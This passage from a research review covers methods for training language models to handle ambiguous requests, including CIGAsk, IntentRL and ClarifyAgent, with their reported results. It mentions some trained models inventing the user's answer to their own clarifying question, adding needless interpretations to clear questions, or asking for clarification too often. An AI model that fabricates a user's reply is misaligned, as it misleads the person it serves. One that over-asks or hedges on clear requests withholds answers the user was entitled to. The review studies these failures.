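If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.3 to 0.9, the gain is log 3, about 1.10. If the user only repeats the request, the gain is close to zero. A fixed copy of the model calculates these probabilities. When Li and colleagues had the model being trained calculate them instead, it asked about only 23 per cent of the ambiguous questions, and its answer score fell from 0.80 to 0.61. Each of these results comes from a single training run, so small differences between versions may be due to chance.

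Without the reward for asking at the right time, about twice as many of the model's attempts at clarification failed. It sometimes wrote a question and then made up the user's answer, or restated the request without asking anything.

### Giving every reading its own answer

Training can also teach a model to cover several readings in one reply. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) uses the example "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget could apply to both genres or only to thrillers. Its model, IntentRL, states each reading and gives the matching database query. The user can then choose one without first answering a clarifying question.

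Saparina and Lapata trained Qwen3 4B with different rewards for ambiguous and clear requests. For an ambiguous request, the reward was the share of the correct answers that the model found. For a clear request, it was the share of the model's answers that were correct, so each unnecessary interpretation lowered the reward. Training required only the correct answers, not descriptions of the interpretations.

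On ambiguous database requests, IntentRL found every correct answer 74 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for the same model trained to imitate examples and 18 per cent for a prompted model with 235 billion parameters. On ambiguous questions about short passages, IntentRL found every answer 61 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the same model with a prompt alone. Its answers to these questions were also closer to the correct ones than ACT's, averaging 83 per cent similarity against 75, although ACT used an older base model.

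IntentRL often invented extra readings for clear questions about passages. Only 41 per cent of its answers to these questions were correct, about the same as before training, although its answers included the right one for 91 per cent of the questions. Most clear questions therefore probably received at least one wrong answer. Saparina and Lapata consider extra readings safer than a silent guess, but a user who asked a clear question has to work out which answer to ignore. IntentRL did better on clear database requests, where 75 per cent of its answers were correct. One reason may be that running a query shows exactly whether it is right, which gives a more reliable reward than comparing words.

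Annotators judged about 90 per cent of the model's stated interpretations compatible with the answers it paired with them. Some interpretations were useless, such as "The question is ambiguous", which the model sometimes paired with the answer "Unknown".

### Does the training carry over to other questions?

Training on a very narrow set of examples can improve a model's replies to other questions. Ellinger and Groh trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,388 pairs of replies to conversations that end in "Why can it fly?" In each pair, the better reply came from another model and named everything that could fly and nothing else. They tested the trained model on other questions about two things, such as "Why is it sweet?" The share of correct replies rose from 13 to 96 per cent, and from 14 to 92 per cent when the user asked for simple language.

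Training also cut the model's plain answers from 92 per cent of its replies to 4 per cent. After training, 60 per cent of replies asked for clarification and 36 per cent hedged. Since every clarifying question counted as correct, a model that always asked would have scored 100 per cent. The comparison also used only conversations in which two things fit the question, so it doesn't show whether the trained model would still ask what "it" means when only one thing fits.

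Ellinger and Groh also tested whether training on unclear pronouns, such as "it", helped the model define words with several meanings, such as "bat". After training, the share of replies that gave or acknowledged more than one meaning rose from 15 to 98 per cent in French and from 7 to almost 100 per cent in Russian. In English, the share was already 97 per cent for ordinary definitions, which left little room for improvement. It rose from 7 to 13 per cent for definitions aimed at a five-year-old, but fell from 64 to 61 per cent for definitions in simple language.

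The type of training may also affect how well it carries over to new databases. Saparina and Lapata tested their database models on AmbiQT, a collection of requests about more complex databases that the models had not seen. The model trained to imitate examples found every correct answer only 9 per cent of the time, down from 59 per cent on the original data. IntentRL's rate fell from 74 to 49 per cent, still above the much larger model's 38 per cent with a prompt.

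The evidence that CIGAsk's training carries over to new datasets is weaker. Li and colleagues trained it separately on each of their three main datasets, so its good results on all three don't show that what it learned from one works on another. On two collections it hadn't trained on, it asked for clarification on 5.6 per cent of the quiz questions in TriviaQA and 9.4 per cent of the search queries in NQ Open. Li and colleagues take these low rates as a sign that it doesn't ask too much. But AmbigQA's questions come from NQ Open and more than half of them are ambiguous, so a rate of 9.4 per cent may mean that the model mostly went back to guessing.

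### Users who don't answer clearly

Simulated users make training inexpensive, but most are unusually cooperative. Khebour and Krishnaswamy's scripted shopper always gives the exact detail the model asks for. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o as the user and put the intended meaning in its prompt. Real users may misunderstand a clarifying question, answer only part of it or lose patience. A model trained only with ideal users may overestimate how much information its questions will get.

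Luo and colleagues tested how well prompting methods help a model choose between asking and answering, using their six types of simulated user, some of them vague or contradictory. Reasoning step by step made Llama 3.1 8B ask too often. It answered only 13 per cent of the users who had just supplied the missing details, compared with 48 per cent when it didn't reason first.

Their own system, ClarifyAgent, did much better without any training. It uses a series of prompts to track which details are still missing and infer the type of user. It raised the share of right choices from 71 to 88 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 58 to 88 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. However, when users had supplied the missing details, Qwen2.5-7B answered 85 per cent of the time, down from 97. ClarifyAgent also chooses from the same six user types as the simulation, so it may do less well with real people, who can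 be precise about one detail and vague about the next.
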